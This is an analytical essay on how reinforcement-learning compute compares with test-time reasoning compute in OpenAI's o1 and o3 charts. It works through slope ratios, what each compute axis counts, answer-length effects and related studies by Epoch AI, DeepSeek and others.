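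*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical case for both shapes, deriving a straight line and an S-curve as approximations to the rise in accuracy with the logarithm of RL compute. The derivation limits the error only near a given point on the curve. Cheng and colleagues also trained an open 14-billion-parameter model with RL for 200 steps, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once with 5,000 coding problems added. When they fitted such curves to predict accuracy later in training, the reliability of the predictions varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

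The assumed shape of the curve has little effect on the slope ratio, but the 10,000 figure depends on it because much of the distance that figure covers lies outside the training panel. The following RL factors all use the same two training endpoints, 33% and 66%, and differ only in the assumed shape.

| Assumed shape of the training curve | RL factor to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 4,300 |
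| Logistic curve that levels off at 100% | 11,000 |
| Logistic curve that levels off at 90% | 19,000 |
| Logistic curve that levels off at 80% | No amount is enough |

Even the last of these curves stays within about 2.2 points of a straight line between 33% and 66%, so we can't rule it out from the training panel. But a ceiling that low is unlikely, because the later o3 chart reaches about 88%. A ceiling of 90% is harder to rule out, because an exam may contain a few questions that a model can't solve within its usual length of reasoning, however much RL it has had. The floor is less of a problem, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a guess is almost never right.

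A commenter on the forum version of *How well does RL scale?* made a more basic objection to the use of slopes. Before an S-curve reaches its plateau, adding inference may well be a more efficient use of compute than adding RL, but the commenter argued that the purpose of RL is to raise the plateau. GPT-5 with a huge amount of inference compute is much better than GPT-4 with a huge amount, so GPT-5's plateau is higher. Ord replied that RL does make longer reasoning productive, and that he thinks most of its benefit comes from this. Developers still have to pay for the longer reasoning each time they use the model.

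The objection doesn't change the ratio but limits what it describes, because two slopes measured between 20% and 80% can't show how high either curve would eventually go. If RL raises the highest score that any amount of inference can reach, then adding inference alone would never reach some scores, and no ratio between the two exists for those scores.

### Which of the claims hold

The RL line is shallower than the test-time line, a conclusion about as secure as anything read off an unlabeled chart can be. Accuracy runs from 33% to 66% in the training panel and from 20% to 80% in the test-time panel. Because the second range contains the first, the test-time line has the steeper average slope on any scale that ranks higher accuracy above lower, such as points or logits, if both panels span the same factor of compute. The slopes would be equal only if the dot readings were wrong by a combined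 27 points. That is nearly seven standard errors if the error is 2 points per dot, and still one and a half if it is 9. Fitting a line to all the dots would distinguish the slopes more clearly.

A ratio near one half is also reasonable, if "near" means roughly 0.45 to 0.65. The lower part of that range has more support, since the ratio is 0.49 or 0.50 on three of the four accuracy scales. Ord's rule that ten times as much RL is worth about three times as much inference is a good way to express the ratio, though "about three or four times" would be more cautious.

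The factor of 10,000 is much less firm. The same range of ratios gives anything from about 1,200 to 28,000, even if the training curve doesn't bend after its last dot. It would be defensible to say that the trend leads to a factor in the thousands or tens of thousands, but four rounded accuracies are not precise enough to support 10,000 as a measured exchange rate. Further calculations have the same problem. For example, Ord estimates that RL would need a 1,000,000-fold increase to match one generation of GPT progress. That estimate starts from a thousandfold increase in inference, so the RL factor is 1,000^(1/r), where r is the ratio. At a ratio of 0.55 it is about 280,000, and at 0.45 it is 4.6 million.

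## What do the two compute axes count?

A slope ratio of about one half compares reinforcement learning (RL) with longer thinking only if the training axis counts RL compute and the test-time axis counts compute spent on a longer chain of thought. OpenAI's labels, "train-time compute" and "test-time compute", can be read in other ways. Some readings would lower the ratio, making RL look even worse than Ord thought, and others would raise it.

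### RL compute or all training compute?

The best evidence that the training axis counts only RL is OpenAI's wording. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* introduces its figure on competition mathematics by reporting gains from more "reinforcement learning (RL) compute" and more "test-time inference compute", and distinguishes both from conventional pre-training.

Epoch AI came to the same view of the later o3 chart by ruling out total training compute. The weakest version of o1 on that chart scores around 25% on the AIME with four orders of magnitude less compute than o3. Leading models struggled with the exam until late 2024, so a model with that little total training would probably do very badly on it. If the axis counted total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 with most of the pre-training missing, which would be strange.

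The same argument applies to the original panel, although the panel covers only two orders of magnitude. If its axis showed total compute, the leftmost dot could be a model that scored 33% with a hundredth of the final model's total training compute, when GPT-4o scored 9% to 12%. Or OpenAI could have kept one pre-trained model and added RL, but total compute would then grow a hundredfold only if the RL eventually used at least 99 times as much compute as the pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's, Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage used about 20% as much compute as pre-training.

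If the axis instead showed total compute, the true ratio would be below one half. Either RL started from a single pre-trained model and its compute grew more than a hundredfold to produce the same 33 points, or pre-training compute grew too and produced some of those points.

### Where does the count start?

Developers often train a model on worked solutions before they begin RL. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on responses from OpenAI's o3-mini. Microsoft then used only 90 steps of RL, which took less than 0.01% as much compute as the model's pre-training. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes it unclear what should count as reasoning training.

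OpenAI had no earlier public reasoning model to copy from, but it could have trained o1 on worked examples first, or run an earlier round of RL. It has resumed RL from a finished model at least once. It built o1-ioi, its entry for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, by continuing RL from the o1 checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with a focus on programming problems. If the compute axis on a chart of that run started from zero, it would omit all the RL that had gone into o1.

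The first dot in the training panel is already about 20 points above GPT-4o. On Ord's line, climbing from 10% to 33% takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude of RL compute, so OpenAI may have included that RL in its compute count without plotting it. A training stage left out of the count could equally have produced the gain, and the panel would look the same.

If the axis leaves out a stage, counting it would raise the ratio, because the dots would then span a smaller multiple of compute. With Ord's endpoints, a stage that used only 7.5% as much compute as all the plotted RL would cut the range from 2 orders of magnitude to 1.1, and the two panels would then have equal average slopes.

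Ord's pessimism about future RL could still be justified even if the omission wiped out the difference between the averages. Someone deciding whether to scale RL up by another factor of ten needs the slope at the right-hand end, which would barely change because 7.5% is a small addition to the full run.

### One run or several?

The words "during training" in the training panel's title suggest that the points are checkpoints from a single run. Researchers commonly draw RL curves this way. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted its performance at 100,000. Such a curve shows the progress of one run, but a developer choosing a budget needs the best score available at each budget, which can be higher than the run's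 score at that point.

The two differ because settings that suit a long run are wasteful in a short one. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the compute spent on generating attempts as

C = B · n · M

where B is the number of problems in a batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of times training updates the model. Their algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same problem. More attempts make each update more reliable, but the same budget then pays for fewer updates.

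Cheng, Xie and colleagues used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three open models and found that the best number of attempts per problem, n, rises with the compute budget before levelling off. Runs with a small n gained quickly and then stalled, while runs with a larger n kept improving. On the easier of their two main problem sets, an n of 512 worked best at the largest budgets. An early checkpoint from that run would score lower than a run that had used the same compute with a much smaller n.

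Khatri and colleagues saw the same pattern with other settings. Raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens and using larger batches each slowed early progress but led to a better model in the end. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that, on grade-school mathematics problems, 5 attempts per problem made better use of early compute than 64, but both settings reached similar peaks. The sources agree that the more compute-intensive setting starts slowly, but disagree about how much it gains in the end.

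OpenAI presumably set up the o1 run for a large budget. If so, the left-hand dots are lower than they would be if OpenAI had tuned a separate run for each budget, which makes the line too steep and the slope ratio too high. The line would instead be too shallow if OpenAI had kept training past its planned budget, because the right-hand dots would then be too low. That seems less likely for a flagship model, though o1 was the company's first of its kind and its researchers may not have known when to stop.

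### How did OpenAI vary test-time compute?

*OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), from Interconnects, a newsletter on how companies train language models, considers several ways OpenAI could have made the right-hand panel. OpenAI could have changed the number of branches in a search over reasoning steps, or told the model in the prompt how long it could think. It could also have sampled many answers without controlling their length, sorted them into bins by token count, and plotted the accuracy of each bin.

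Binning would mix up length with difficulty. A model tends to write more when a question is hard, so the long bins would fill with questions it was likely to get wrong. Interconnects gives a partial remedy, which is to collect enough samples of every question. Any leftover effect would flatten the line, so the slope for deliberately longer thinking would be steeper than the line and the ratio would be lower.

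However, OpenAI probably did have a way to control how long o1 thought. Its announcement mentions a "maximal" setting, which implies that there were others, and three months later OpenAI (2024) gave developers a parameter for this called reasoning_effort. It also seems doubtful that o1 used search. According to Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, an OpenAI representative told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", although the newsletter warned that this might not be the whole story.

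That leaves a single chain of thought whose length would have to vary a hundredfold. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* gives output limits of about 32,768 tokens for o1-preview and 65,536 for o1-mini, a smaller model in the same family. A hundredth of those limits is roughly 330 and 660 tokens, about the length of a brief written solution. A hundredfold range is therefore possible, but it would cover nearly every length from a short answer to the output limit.

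### Zhang and Chen's reconstruction

Hugh Zhang and Celia Chen tried to rebuild the test-time panel from outside OpenAI. They gave o1-mini 30 AIME questions and asked it to use a set number of tokens, from 2^4 (16) to 2^11 (2,048). The model used about eight times as many tokens as they requested, so single answers reached about 2^14 tokens (16,384). They used majority voting to go higher, up to 2^17 tokens (131,072) per question. Accuracy leveled off near 70%. The experiment cost about $50. Zhang and Chen warned that it was a reconstruction and not a replication.

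If the factor of eight also held for the short requests, single answers ran from 2^7 to 2^14 tokens, a 128-fold range slightly wider than that of OpenAI's panel. So longer reasoning could cover the whole panel without voting, even for outsiders who could control the length only by asking the model.

In the reconstruction, which used o1-mini, the last eightfold increase in compute came from voting, and the curve ended in a plateau. OpenAI's dots keep rising to about 80%. Since o1-mini is the smaller model, its plateau doesn't show where o1's would be, but the difference in shape is some evidence that OpenAI's panel doesn't include a long stretch of voting.

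OpenAI's published scores support the same conclusion. The top dot lies between o1's 74.4% with one sample and its 83.3% with a vote over 64 samples, so a little voting could explain its height. But voting gained o1 only about 5 points for each tenfold increase in samples. At that rate, the climb from 74% to 80% would take up more than half the panel's width, and the line would have an obvious bend. The first few votes usually help most, so a short stretch of voting at the top remains possible.

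If the test-time results include some majority voting, it probably flattened the line, and longer reasoning alone would give a lower slope ratio. *L1* (2025), a study of models trained to keep to a requested length, found that majority voting was almost always worse than longer reasoning for the same number of tokens.

*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It tested the reasoning model QwQ and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and found that sampling separate answers improved coverage (the chance that at least one answer is right) more per token than repeatedly revising one answer. But it prompted the models to revise their work up to 40 times, and they had not learned to use extra length that way. OpenAI trained o1 with RL to use its chain of thought productively, so *L1* is probably the closer comparison.

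### A straight line from guessing repeatedly

A commenter on the forum LessWrong showed how little the shape of the test-time curve reveals about the method. The commenter's model has 100 questions in order of difficulty. The chance of solving question i in one attempt is

p(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(i − h)))

where h is the question on which the chance is one half, and k controls how quickly the questions get harder. The solver makes N independent attempts and gets credit if any of them is right, which is called best-of-N sampling. Its chance on question i is therefore 1 − (1 − p(i))^N. The commenter chose h so that one attempt per question gives a score of 20%.

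With k at 0.08, the expected score is about 20% for 1 attempt, 36% for 3, 52% for 10, 66% for 30 and 80% for 100. These scores are within about 2.5 points of a straight line against the logarithm of N. The model includes neither longer reasoning nor learning from mistakes, yet its score rises from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase, as in OpenAI's panel.

ARC Prize compared o1's chart with a result from Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write up to 2,048 programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle and checked them against the puzzle's worked examples. His accuracy also rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs.

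Both cases depend on being able to recognise a right answer. ARC-AGI puzzles come with examples that a program can be tested on. AIME questions don't, so a solver without the answer key can't tell which of its 100 attempts to submit. If OpenAI had used the key to choose, the panel would show coverage, and its pass@1 label would be wrong. The slope for answers that o1 could submit without the key would then probably be shallower, and the slope ratio higher. It would be odd for OpenAI to mislabel the chart, so the model is better treated as a warning about the straight line than as a theory of o1.

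The commenter also let the solver split each question into parts that it could check separately. The slope then rose roughly in proportion to the number of parts, assuming, generously, that splitting takes no compute and never leads to a dead end. So even within repeated sampling, the slope depends on how well the solver uses its attempts.

### Which version of o1?

The test-time panel needs one fixed model, and the choice of model affects the slope. Ord argues in *How well does RL scale?* that most of RL's benefit comes from making longer chains of thought productive. If so, the test-time line should get steeper as training proceeds, and an early checkpoint would give a higher slope ratio than a late one.

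The last points in the two panels probably don't show the same model under the same conditions. The last training dot is at about 66%, which the test-time line reaches after 1.5 orders of magnitude, at about a third of its maximum compute. If both panels show the same final model, OpenAI must have tested the training checkpoints with only a third of the maximum test-time compute. If it tested them at the maximum, the test-time panel must show a stronger model. The ratio would then compare the training slope of one model with the test-time slope of a better one, and a fair comparison would probably give a higher ratio.

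A stronger version would also help explain the top dot, which is at about 80%, above o1's reported 74.4%. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that a newly trained version, o1-2024-12-17, scored 79.2% on the 2024 AIME in a single attempt. That version came too late to be in the September chart, but its score shows that a modest amount of further work on o1 was enough to reach about 80% without voting.

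Testing differences could also explain part of the gap. o1-preview scores 42.0% in the December table but 44.6% in the September announcement. A similar shift, plus a few points of error in reading the image, would account for the difference between 74% and 80%. If the top dot belongs at 74%, the test-time line is shallower and the ratio is higher.

The units are also a minor uncertainty. Tokens late in a long chain take more compute than early ones, because the model has to process more preceding text. If OpenAI plotted tokens and called them compute, actual compute grew by more than a hundredfold across the panel. The true test-time slope would then be shallower, and the ratio would again be higher.

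### How far could the ratio move?

The calculation from Ord's endpoints gives a ratio of 0.55. Each row below changes one assumption in that calculation. The sizes of the changes are only illustrative, because OpenAI has published nothing that would determine them.

| Changed assumption | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Voting supplied the last 5 points and the last half an order of magnitude of the test-time panel | 0.45 |
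| A run tuned for the first training dot's budget would have scored 38% instead of 33% | 0.47 |
| Test-time compute grew 150-fold instead of 100-fold | 0.60 |
| The top test-time dot belongs at 74% | 0.61 |
| An uncounted stage of training cost as much as the RL up to the first dot | 0.65 |
| The model in the training panel would gain 50 points from the test-time range instead of 60 | 0.66 |

The possible errors go in both directions, so they may partly cancel. Most of them would have to be much larger than estimated, or go in the same direction, to bring the ratio to 1. The exception is the uncounted training stage, which could do so if it were a few times larger than the one in the table.

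### Equal multiples and unequal spending

Even if Ord is right about what both axes count, the training axis shows the total compute for a whole training run, while the test-time axis shows the compute used on one question. Moving one order of magnitude to the right multiplies either by ten, but the amounts of compute added are very different.

As a rough guide to scale, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's RL stage took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, cost about $1 million and generated around 2 trillion tokens. If reaching the last dot on o1's training chart cost the same, which is only a guess, reaching the first cost $10,000, and using ten times the training compute of the last would cost another $9 million. If an answer costs one cent, ten times as much thinking adds nine cents. R1's whole RL stage generated about 120 million times as many tokens as one of the longest answers in Zhang and Chen's experiment.

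*late o1 thoughts* (2024), a blog post, discusses an older chart that plots training compute against test-time compute for programs that play Hex, a board game. The chart's two axes differ by a factor of 10^8. The post compares this to choosing between spending a million dollars on training and spending one more cent per use for the same result, and it considers the extra cent obviously worth it. It adds that this is an ideal case, because search has long worked well in two-player games where nothing is hidden from the players. The saving disappears at 100 million uses, when the extra cents add up to a million dollars.

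## Do longer answers during training distort the comparison?

In the test-time panel, the model presumably stays the same and only the compute per answer changes. In the training panel, a late checkpoint may reason both better and for longer than an early one, because RL tends to lengthen a model's chain of thought. If so, part of the rise in that panel comes from extra test-time compute, and Ord's comparison counts that part as a gain from RL. OpenAI didn't publish the length of o1's answers for any dot, so outsiders can't subtract this effect, but they can easily calculate how large it would be for an assumed rate of lengthening.

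### Splitting the training slope

Suppose accuracy depends on both RL compute, C, and answer length, L:

accuracy = a + s·log10(C) + t·log10(L)

Here t is the test-time slope, and s is the fixed-length gain, the number of points that ten times as much RL adds if answers stay the same length. Now suppose that answers lengthen as RL compute grows, with L proportional to C^g. Each tenfold increase in C then raises log10(L) by g, so the slope in the training panel is

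training slope = s + g·t

Ord's endpoints give a training slope of 16.5 points per order of magnitude and a test-time slope of 30, so s = 16.5 − 30g.

| g | Growth in answer length over the training panel | Points per order of magnitude from longer answers | Points left for RL at fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 16.5 |
| 0.25 | 3.2x | 7.5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 10x | 15 | 1.5 |
| 0.55 | 13x | 16.5 | 0 |

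If g is 0, RL alone yields half as much gain as inference, and answers use no more compute than before. If g is 0.25, RL alone yields only 0.3 times as much gain as inference, and the rest comes with answers that use about three times as much compute by the end of the panel. If g is 0.5, RL alone yields a twentieth as much, and the ratio of one half mostly reflects how quickly the answers got longer.

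In the last case, the final checkpoint's answers are ten times as long as the first's. The final checkpoint's dot is at 66%. Based on the test-time line, cutting its answers to the first checkpoint's length would lower its score by 30 points, to 36%. The first checkpoint's dot is at 33%, so at equal length, a hundredfold increase in RL would have added three points.

OpenAI hasn't said which case is closest to the truth, and the equation makes two assumptions that may overstate the effect of longer answers. It uses the same test-time slope for every checkpoint, although the slope probably got steeper as o1 learned to use long chains of thought. If the slope averaged 20 over the run instead of 30, a g of 0.5 would leave 6.5 points for RL instead of 1.5. The equation also assumes that OpenAI didn't limit the length of each checkpoint's answers during testing. If OpenAI held them all to one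 length, g is 0 for the chart, even if answers got longer during training.

The extra tokens also have to be useful. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, gives some support for the logarithmic term. Mistral slightly altered the weights of a trained model in many ways and tested each version. Among versions whose answers averaged 1,500 to 8,000 tokens, reward rose with the logarithm of length. But changing the weights can also change the quality of the reasoning, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length.

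Answers can get longer during training without becoming more accurate. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), researchers rewarded a small image-and-text model directly for writing more. Its answers grew substantially, but its accuracy stayed about the same. Training that rewards only correct answers encourages less padding, so o1's extra tokens were probably more useful than that model's, though perhaps less useful than the test-time panel suggests.

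### What longer answers do to the cost of training

Longer answers also make RL take more compute, since the model has to generate them during training. Jacob, the forum commenter who pointed out that a constant inefficiency can't change a slope, suggested that longer answers can. If the model gets a single right-or-wrong signal for each answer, an answer ten times as long takes about ten times as much compute to provide the same signal. He also suggested that the signal becomes less informative as the model approaches 100% accuracy, and that the model may overfit to its training problems.

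Ord thought that answer length was part of the explanation and calculated its effect if answers lengthened in proportion to the number of training steps, N. Total compute would then grow as N², so the slope on any chart that counts steps instead of compute would have to be halved to give the slope against compute. Jacob agreed and gave the general rule that if length grows as N^k, total compute grows as N^(k+1).

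The same rule gives g. If C grows as N^(k+1), then N grows as C^(1/(k+1)), and length grows as C^(k/(k+1)), so

g = k / (k + 1)

If answer length grows in proportion to training steps, then k = 1 and g = 0.5. On the o1 panels, longer answers alone would then account for 15 of the 16.5 points per order of magnitude. This calculation assumes that growth rate, and no evidence shows that o1's answers grew at that rate.

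In trying to explain why RL scales worse than pre-training, Ord and Jacob considered only the extra compute that longer answers require. But longer answers also raise scores. With k = 1, o1's training slope of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute becomes 33 points per tenfold increase in steps. Ten times as many steps also makes the answers ten times as long, which adds 30 points according to the test-time line. So even if RL had taught o1 nothing except to write more, the training line would have been half as steep as the test-time line. The match with Ord's ratio is suggestive, but could be a coincidence.

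Ord was tentative about the derivation. He hadn't checked it on paper and said it involved "a couple of biggish assumptions". It is also hard to reconcile with another of his estimates from the same discussion, that RL contributes 20% "keeping token-use fixed" if a developer scales RL by half as many orders of magnitude as inference. He got 20% because half the orders of magnitude at half the slope gives a ratio of one to four. That calculation treats the whole training slope as a fixed-length gain, which is right only if g is 0. If g is 0.5, the same calculation gives RL about 2%.

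### How fast did DeepSeek-R1's answers grow?

Ord took the assumption that length grows in proportion to steps from DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, citing a rise from 500 to about 9,000 tokens over 8,000 "episodes". The two token counts are Ord's reading of a chart, since the text of the original version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mentions only growth from "hundreds to thousands" of reasoning tokens. The chart is for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying RL directly to a pre-trained model, without worked examples first.

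"Episodes" is a mistake. According to the current version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the horizontal axis counts training steps. Each step is one update to the model based on 512 answers (16 attempts at each of 32 questions), so 8,000 steps involved about 4.1 million answers. The average length therefore grew by about one token per step, not one per answer. The exponent doesn't change, because the number of answers per step was constant.

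However, an answer length that rises in a straight line from 500 tokens isn't quite proportional to the number of steps. If Ord's reading is right and compute is proportional to tokens generated, the last hundredfold of R1-Zero's training compute began near step 500, when answers averaged about 1,000 tokens. Their average length then grew about ninefold, which makes g about 0.47. With that value, 2.4 points in o1's panels would be left for RL at fixed length.

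R1-Zero's own scores suggest a less extreme split. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose 55 points during training, from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the original paper. At o1's test-time slope, answers 18 times as long would add about 38 points, leaving about 18 for everything else the model learned from RL. This estimate is very rough because the slope comes from another company's model. Much of the remainder could also have come early in training, when a model that had only learned to predict text still had to learn to answer questions reliably.

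DeepSeek also came close to running an experiment on length when, at step 8,200, it doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Accuracy and average length both jumped as a result. Total RL compute had hardly changed, so the jump was not a return on more RL. The current paper follows the run to step 10,400 and gives a final AIME score of 77.9%. The seven-point difference from the original score may roughly indicate the jump's size, although it also includes the effect of the extra steps.

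In the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute the steady growth in thinking time to the model's own adaptation during training. They also acknowledge that R1 still reasons more than it needs to on simple questions, so not all of the extra length was useful.

R1-Zero's rate may not apply to o1. R1-Zero started with short answers, which left plenty of room for growth, whereas o1 was already at 33% by the first dot and may have been writing long chains of thought. DeepSeek's chart also shows answer lengths on its training questions, and answers to AIME questions could have grown faster or slower.

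### Training under a length limit

RL can also shorten answers. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) trained small reasoning models with a strict limit on answer length and gave no reward to answers that reached the limit unfinished. Training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens cut the average AIME answer from Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from about 27,000 tokens to 5,000, even when testers allowed it 64,000. In that run g was negative, so the fixed-length gain was larger than an ordinary training curve would suggest.

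At the 4,000-token limit, the trained model scored 34.8 points higher on the AIME than the model it started from. Part of that gain came from learning to finish within the limit, because the original model ran out of tokens on every question. When Zavidnyi and colleagues interrupted the original model at the limit and made it answer, its score rose by 8.9 points. That leaves a gain of about 26 points from RL with no more tokens per answer, far more than the derivation with g = 0.5 implies.

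But with 64,000 tokens, the trained model scored 30.2 points lower than the original. It had stopped benefiting from extra length. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried to make the trained model continue by removing its final answer and adding the word "Wait", up to four times per question, but its AIME score at 64,000 tokens didn't improve.

So the fixed-length gain depends on the length chosen. The same RL raised the score by about 35 points at one length and lowered it by 30 at another, which the simple equation can't describe because it assumes RL adds the same amount at every length. The equation may fit o1 better, since o1's test-time line keeps rising across the whole panel and shows no sign of a limit learned in training. But OpenAI didn't publish o1's training limit either. If the answers were already close to that limit at the first training dot, they had little room to grow and g could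 be near 0.

### Comparing two Claude models at equal length

The most direct attempt to separate the effect of RL from the effect of longer answers is in Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users call Sonnet 3.6. Users can set how long Sonnet 3.7 thinks, and Epoch AI had tested it at several settings and recorded how many tokens it used.

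Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic axis and drew a line through them. He then measured how far Sonnet 3.6 fell below the line. That gap is the "RL boost", the difference between the two models when they use the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to longer answers. Ord did this for three benchmarks: the hardest level of MATH (a set of competition problems), GPQA Diamond, and OTIS Mock AIME (another version of the AIME).

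| Benchmark | RL boost at equal length, in points | Boost from longer answers, in points | Share from longer answers | g that would split o1's training slope the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% | 0.45 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% | 0.34 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% | 0.51 |

The last column is an extra calculation, and it applies to o1 only if o1's gains during RL divided the same way as the gains between these two Claude models. If they did, RL at fixed length produced between about a twentieth and a fifth as much gain as inference per order of magnitude of compute, well short of half.

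Sonnet 3.7's longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as Sonnet 3.6's answers on MATH, and more than ten times as long on GPQA Diamond. On Mock AIME, Ord reads Sonnet 3.7's line as rising from 20% to 80% for a hundredfold increase in tokens, or 30 points per order of magnitude, the same slope as o1's. At that rate, the 45-point boost takes about 32 times as many tokens, which is consistent with the multiple on MATH. The slopes are lower on the other two benchmarks, at 19 points per order of magnitude on MATH (28 points for 30 times the tokens) and below 15 on GPQA Diamond.

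Ord recognises that a straight line suits Mock AIME poorly, because Sonnet 3.6 scores near zero, where the true curve must flatten out. He reports that whichever S-curve he fits, the RL boost stays much smaller than the boost from longer answers.

The comparison also assumes that Anthropic built Sonnet 3.7 by adding RL to Sonnet 3.6, which the company hasn't confirmed. Ord argues that a mistake here would only help his case, because the measured RL boost would include any other improvements in Sonnet 3.7 and so be too large. But the measured boost could also be too small. Sonnet 3.6 was a finished product, so Anthropic may already have given it some RL on reasoning problems, and Sonnet 3.7's training may have started from an earlier checkpoint without that RL.

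A bigger difficulty is that the split between RL and longer answers depends on the answer length at which the models are compared. Ord compares them at the length of Sonnet 3.6's short answers. Suppose that forcing Sonnet 3.6 to write 30 times as much would raise its Mock AIME score by only 10 points. At that longer length, Sonnet 3.7 would be 39 points ahead, and RL would seem to account for most of the total gain of 49 points. Both calculations would be correct, because the large gain requires both RL and longer answers. The 92% is best understood as the share of the improvement that users get only when the model generates more tokens, since much of that share might not have been available to a model without the RL.

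### Epoch AI's even split

Ord's analysis partly responded to Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who had used the same pair of models and concluded that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. They measured both as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase an ordinary model's pre-training compute to match the reasoning model. To estimate this, they fitted an S-curve of benchmark scores against pre-training compute, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute the ordinary model had used.

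For the step from Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7, the central estimate was around 10x, with individual results between 1x and 100x. Ho and Berg separated the two effects by testing Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking turned off. They credited training with its gain over Sonnet 3.6, and test-time compute with the further gain from turning thinking on. The two factors were roughly equal, so a total of 10x would be the product of about 3x from each.

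Epoch AI found that even with extended thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6, and that turning it on multiplied this by another 10 to 20. On a line that rises 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, two to three times as many tokens corresponds to 9 to 14 points on Mock AIME, compared with 4 points for Ord's RL boost. Epoch AI's figure for training therefore includes some of the gain from longer answers, which Ord counts under inference. This explains much of the disagreement, although the two analyses also use different units.

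If o1's training gains were split evenly between longer answers and RL at fixed length, RL would account for about 8 points per order of magnitude, a little over a quarter of the gain from inference. Epoch AI describes its estimates as highly uncertain because it had few models to work with, some benchmark questions may have leaked into training data, and other algorithmic improvements could have affected the results. The split also depends on how long the model thinks, which is a weakness of Ord's method too. On Mock AIME, limiting Sonnet 3.7 to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6 would cut the share of the improvement attributed to longer answers from 92% to about 78%.

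The extra length may not be permanent, either. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that RL's gains come largely with longer outputs, but notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. So a developer may be able to let answers grow while a model learns to reason, then shorten them. If the shorter answers are nearly as accurate, a split measured partway through that process understates what training can eventually achieve at a fixed length.

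## Do later charts agree with the reading?

Ord supports the ratio of one half with several OpenAI charts released after the o1 announcement. Only one plots accuracy against training compute. The rest compare models at different inference settings, so they test the ratio indirectly or test only its inference side.

### The o3 launch chart

OpenAI released o3, the successor to o1, on 16 April 2025, and showed the training chart about 19 minutes into the launch video. The chart plots accuracy on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis. Ord calls the exam another version of the AIME and doesn't give the year. By his reading, o1's dots cover three orders of magnitude of training compute and o3's cover one more, while accuracy rises from about 26% to 88%.

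Those figures give a slope of 15.5 points per order of magnitude. The table shows the earlier calculation for the o1 panel beside the same calculation for the new chart.

| Chart | Points per order of magnitude | RL factor from 20% to 80% | Logits per order of magnitude | RL factor from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 training panel | 16.5 | 4,300 | 0.69 | 11,000 |
| o3 launch chart | 15.5 | 7,400 | 0.76 | 4,500 |

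The new slope is slightly shallower in percentage points but slightly steeper in logits, because the dots reach 88%, where each further point is harder to gain. Both differences are too small to mean much.

This chart is better evidence for the size of the RL factor than the o1 training panel. If each end dot is off by two points, the factor ranges from about 4,300 to 14,000, compared with 1,800 to 14,000 for the same errors in the o1 panel. The calculation also extrapolates only from 20% to 26%, which is about 0.4 of the 3.9 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.6 of 3.6 for the o1 panel.

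The line can't continue much further, because another tenfold increase would add 15.5 points and put the next model at 103.5%. One of the presenters joked that extending the line would give o4 a score of 110%.

The chart has no test-time line, so to calculate a slope ratio, a reader has to take the test-time slope of 30 points per order of magnitude from the original o1 chart. This gives a ratio of 0.52 in points or 0.55 in logits. The chart can therefore confirm the ratio's numerator, but it adds no evidence about the denominator.

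### Does the axis count RL?

Epoch AI concluded from the same chart that o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1. That conclusion isn't an independent measurement, because it relies on the same image. In the machine transcript in Coconote's *OpenAI's New AI Models Overview*, a presenter says that OpenAI put in "more than 10 times the training compute" of o1 to produce o3, although Epoch AI believed that the presenters had explained nothing about the chart aloud. The discussion in the transcript then turns to scaling RL the way the company had once scaled pre-training.

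A comparison with pre-training also gives reason to think that the tenfold increase refers to RL. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If total training compute had risen tenfold from o1 to o3, o3's RL would have used at least nine times as much compute as GPT-4o's entire pre-training, but Ord reports that it is widely believed to have used much less than pre-training.

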